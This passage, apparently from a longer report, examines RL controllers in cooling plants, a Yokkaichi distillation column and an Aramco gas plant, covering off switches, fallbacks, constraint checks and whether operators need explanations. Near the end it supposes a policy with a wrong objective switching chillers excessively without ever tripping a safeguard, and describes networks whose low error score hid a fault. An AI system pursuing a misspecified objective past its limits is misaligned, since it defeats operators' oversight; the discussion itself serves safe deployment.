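In 5% of steps, or about 14 of the 288 decisions a day, the controller explored instead. It still applied the limits, but when calculating the power score, it subtracted the spread instead of adding it. B would then score 195 and C 225, so B would be the likelier choice, because trying it would provide more information about the plant. An explanation that justified an exploratory action by its efficiency would be wrong.

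The energy prediction was the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues chose a fixed horizon partly because facility managers understand it more easily than discounting. A manager can compare the prediction with the meter 15 minutes later. The drawback is that a 15-minute horizon is too short to count the later benefit of pre-cooling a building.

Starting or stopping a chiller has longer-lasting effects, partly because the plant's constraints allowed a chiller to switch on and off only once every two hours. The team wrote rules for this decision, based on expert knowledge and past data, instead of leaving it to the networks. An operator who wanted to know why a second chiller had started could have read the rule behind it.

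The building management system accepted the controller's recommendations only after its operator flipped a switch, and it checked the commands before passing them to the equipment. Control returned automatically to the conventional rules if the controller broke a constraint by more than the allowed amount or found no permitted action. The research team and the system's provider could also switch the controller off manually if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Trane then had to flip the switch again before AI control could resume.

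To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the learned controller and the conventional rules for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each changeover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This method gives much stronger evidence than a comparison with past energy use. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had improved the conventional rules beforehand. In one trial, whose results the paper charts, it kept readings within their limits about as often as the rules did. However, the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller when the temperature and load were high.

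### Faults that a good score can hide

Early versions of the networks often made predictions from the state of the plant alone, without using the settings they were supposed to compare. Their average error on the logs was still low because the conventional controller had rarely varied many of its settings. A controller with this fault might stay within its limits for weeks, so operators could not rely on the constraint checks or the switch to expose it.

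Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing inputs by hand. They took a recorded state, changed one setting, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as they expected from expert knowledge and past data. For example, they would change two chillers to one at a low load, which should reduce energy use. They turned a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests and combined the results:

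score = average over r and d of |predicted change − expected change| / n_r

Here r is a relationship, d is a recorded state, and n_r puts the relationships on a common scale. This score, rather than the ordinary prediction error, became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

To correct the fault, the team gave each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it, and accepted a higher prediction error in some cases. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team then trained them only on data from periods when the learned controller was running, although the conventional controller had produced about ten times as much data.

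Some of the constraints were wrong too. Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. When the team compared the two controllers' decisions, they found that the constraints had kept the learned controller from taking some actions that the conventional one took. They worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

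The comparisons also revealed a sensible action that looked like a mistake. The controller could set a chiller to 47 °F, although the supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F (about 7 °C). The chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared pipe, so the water in the pipe would be at 45 °F. An operator who saw only the setting would have had good reason to stop the controller. But after a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would make the water too warm until the networks adapted.

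The engineers' explanations of the controller were for their own use. Luo and colleagues describe no explanations of individual actions for the facility managers, although the controller had already calculated the information needed for contrastive explanations when it predicted the energy use and the constrained readings for the chosen settings and for thousands of alternatives.

### A distillation column and a gas plant

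A policy has run for much longer at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. It controls two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust these valves by hand about every 15 minutes, because conventional controllers couldn't keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the policy and developed its algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

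Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports on a 2026 talk about the project by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura. Engineers trained the policy in a simulator built from plant data, then studied its behaviour and retrained it if they found it hard to explain or saw no clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. If the recommendations came as often as the operators' earlier adjustments, the operators had more than 17,000 chances to compare the policy's choices with their own.

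The policy controlled the valves directly only after this. It had to stay within rule-based limits, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remained active, and operators could stop the policy at any time. Sakura stressed that the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

The first run under direct control lasted 35 days in early 2022, with no manual takeover and no substandard product. After almost a year of testing, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the policy, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. The 40% covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, and the announcement doesn't describe a controlled comparison like the one at the cooling plants. Sakura said in 2026 that the technology had operated for more than four years without model-related problems.

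The operators were nervous at first. Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recall that several operators phoned during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. One employee said they weren't worried, since the plant had its own safety equipment and staff could always return to normal operation. The staff now describe the policy's reliability as 100%. No operating record could establish that figure, and it comes from a satisfied customer on a supplier's website, but it does show that the staff came to trust the policy.

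Yokogawa followed the same pattern at a much larger site. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated RL policies were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The companies trained the policies in a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. In early results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gas, and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

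RL control is now a standard function of CENTUM, Yokogawa's main plant control system, in the version that went on sale on 19 November 2026 (Yokogawa, 2026). Operators can monitor the AI from their usual console, much as they would monitor a PID loop, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). The policy is still harder to understand than a PID loop. The new version also includes a separate tool that estimates product quality and shows how much each variable contributed to the estimate, but Le Fil IA mentions no such display for the controller.

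### Must operators have an explanation first?

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote that people must understand a policy's longer-term aim before they will support it. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, Tan and Hoffmann (2026) similarly claim, from their experience at the engineering company ABB, that plant operators and technicians will turn software off the first time it produces wrong output that they can't explain. Tan and Hoffmann give no data for this, though Siang and O'Connor describe similar reactions to conventional optimisers.

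The claim depends on three premises: operators can reject the policy, surprising actions make them want to, and only an explanation can settle their doubts. The first holds at the Google, Trane and ENEOS sites, where operators could return to conventional control. The phone calls at Yokkaichi support the second. But the third was false at Yokkaichi, where operators grew comfortable with the policy by watching it work, with other safety equipment in place. Google's operators even asked for more automation, though the published account doesn't mention the system giving reasons for its recommendations.

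Operators can therefore accept a policy without explanations of its individual actions. These cases can't show how often explanations would change whether operators accept a policy, because companies publicise successful deployments and probably don't announce the ones that operators switch off. The Yokkaichi operators also had partial substitutes for explanations. Engineers had already rejected behaviour they found hard to explain, and six months of recommendations had given the operators a good idea of what the policy would do. Explanations aren't sufficient for deployment either, as the compressed-air policy had detailed charts of its inputs but never ran the real compressors.

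Operators who phone for permission to stop a controller may not believe that the decision is theirs. An off switch protects the plant less if the person next to it waits for approval, so operators need to be told clearly that they may use it without asking.

### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Even if operators will accept an opaque policy, it may be unwise to give them one. The philosopher Alex John London considered this problem for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) and argued that careful testing of results can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and plausible theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong. If an opaque system has proved accurate at a specific task, rejecting it for a less accurate but explainable one could harm patients.

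The cooling trials provide evidence of this kind, since they measured energy use and constraint violations directly. However, a controller is harder to validate than a system that reads medical scans, because its actions change the conditions it will face next. A plant also can't easily run two controllers at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how Facebook tested a notification policy on a fraction of its traffic, but a plant with a single distillation column can't split its operation that way. Even the cooling team had to alternate days between controllers.

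Retraining makes a controller's good record harder to interpret. The commercial cooling controller was retrained every day, so the networks running in October were not the ones that had saved energy in August. The trial therefore tested the whole procedure, including the training, the limits and the engineers' corrections, more than any particular network. At Yokkaichi, a revised model went into use in April 2022, so the 35-day run is evidence about an earlier version.

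On the same assumptions as for Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours, even four years without a failure would still be compatible with one every 16 months. The owner might tolerate that rate if interlocks reliably stop the column before anyone gets hurt, but without them the same record would be far too short. Independent safeguards therefore strengthen London's argument, because the owner needs less evidence from the record.

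### What limits and switches can miss

The main reply to this argument is that limits and switches restrict the harm a policy can do, but don't identify the cause of an error or show that the policy has the wrong objective. When the commercial cooling controller handed control back to the conventional rules, the handover protected the occupants, but the team still had to find out what had caused it. The cause could have been missing data, a faulty sensor, conflicting constraints or a bug, and the problem could have recurred if the team had simply switched the controller on again.

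A wrong objective can be harder to notice because it may never trigger a safeguard. Under the two-hour rule at the cooling plants, a policy rewarded only for saving electricity could start a chiller twelve times a day without breaking any limit. The heating policy at the ETA Research Factory had a milder problem of this kind. It ignored changes in the electricity price, which no safety limit would have prevented. When ENEOS adopted its policy, Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, called reward design the key to reinforcement learning.

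Finding a wrong objective doesn't always require an explanation of the network, however. Counting compressor starts would expose the excessive switching. Explanations are more useful for problems that nobody has thought to measure. In the strategy game that Anderson and colleagues studied, for example, only people who had seen the reward bars noticed that the policy overestimated the penalties for hitting its own side.

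A fallback also has to keep working. At the two cooling plants, the fallback was a program that controlled the equipment every other day during the trials. At Yokkaichi, the fallback is for operators to adjust the two valves by hand, which they have seldom had to do since 2022. Staff there say that people can learn new techniques by watching the policy, and there is no evidence that the operators have lost their old skills. But when ENEOS adopted the policy, one of its managers called the retirement of experienced staff a severe challenge for the industry. New operators may never have controlled the column by hand, so the plant would need to train them to do it before it could rely on manual control as a fallback.
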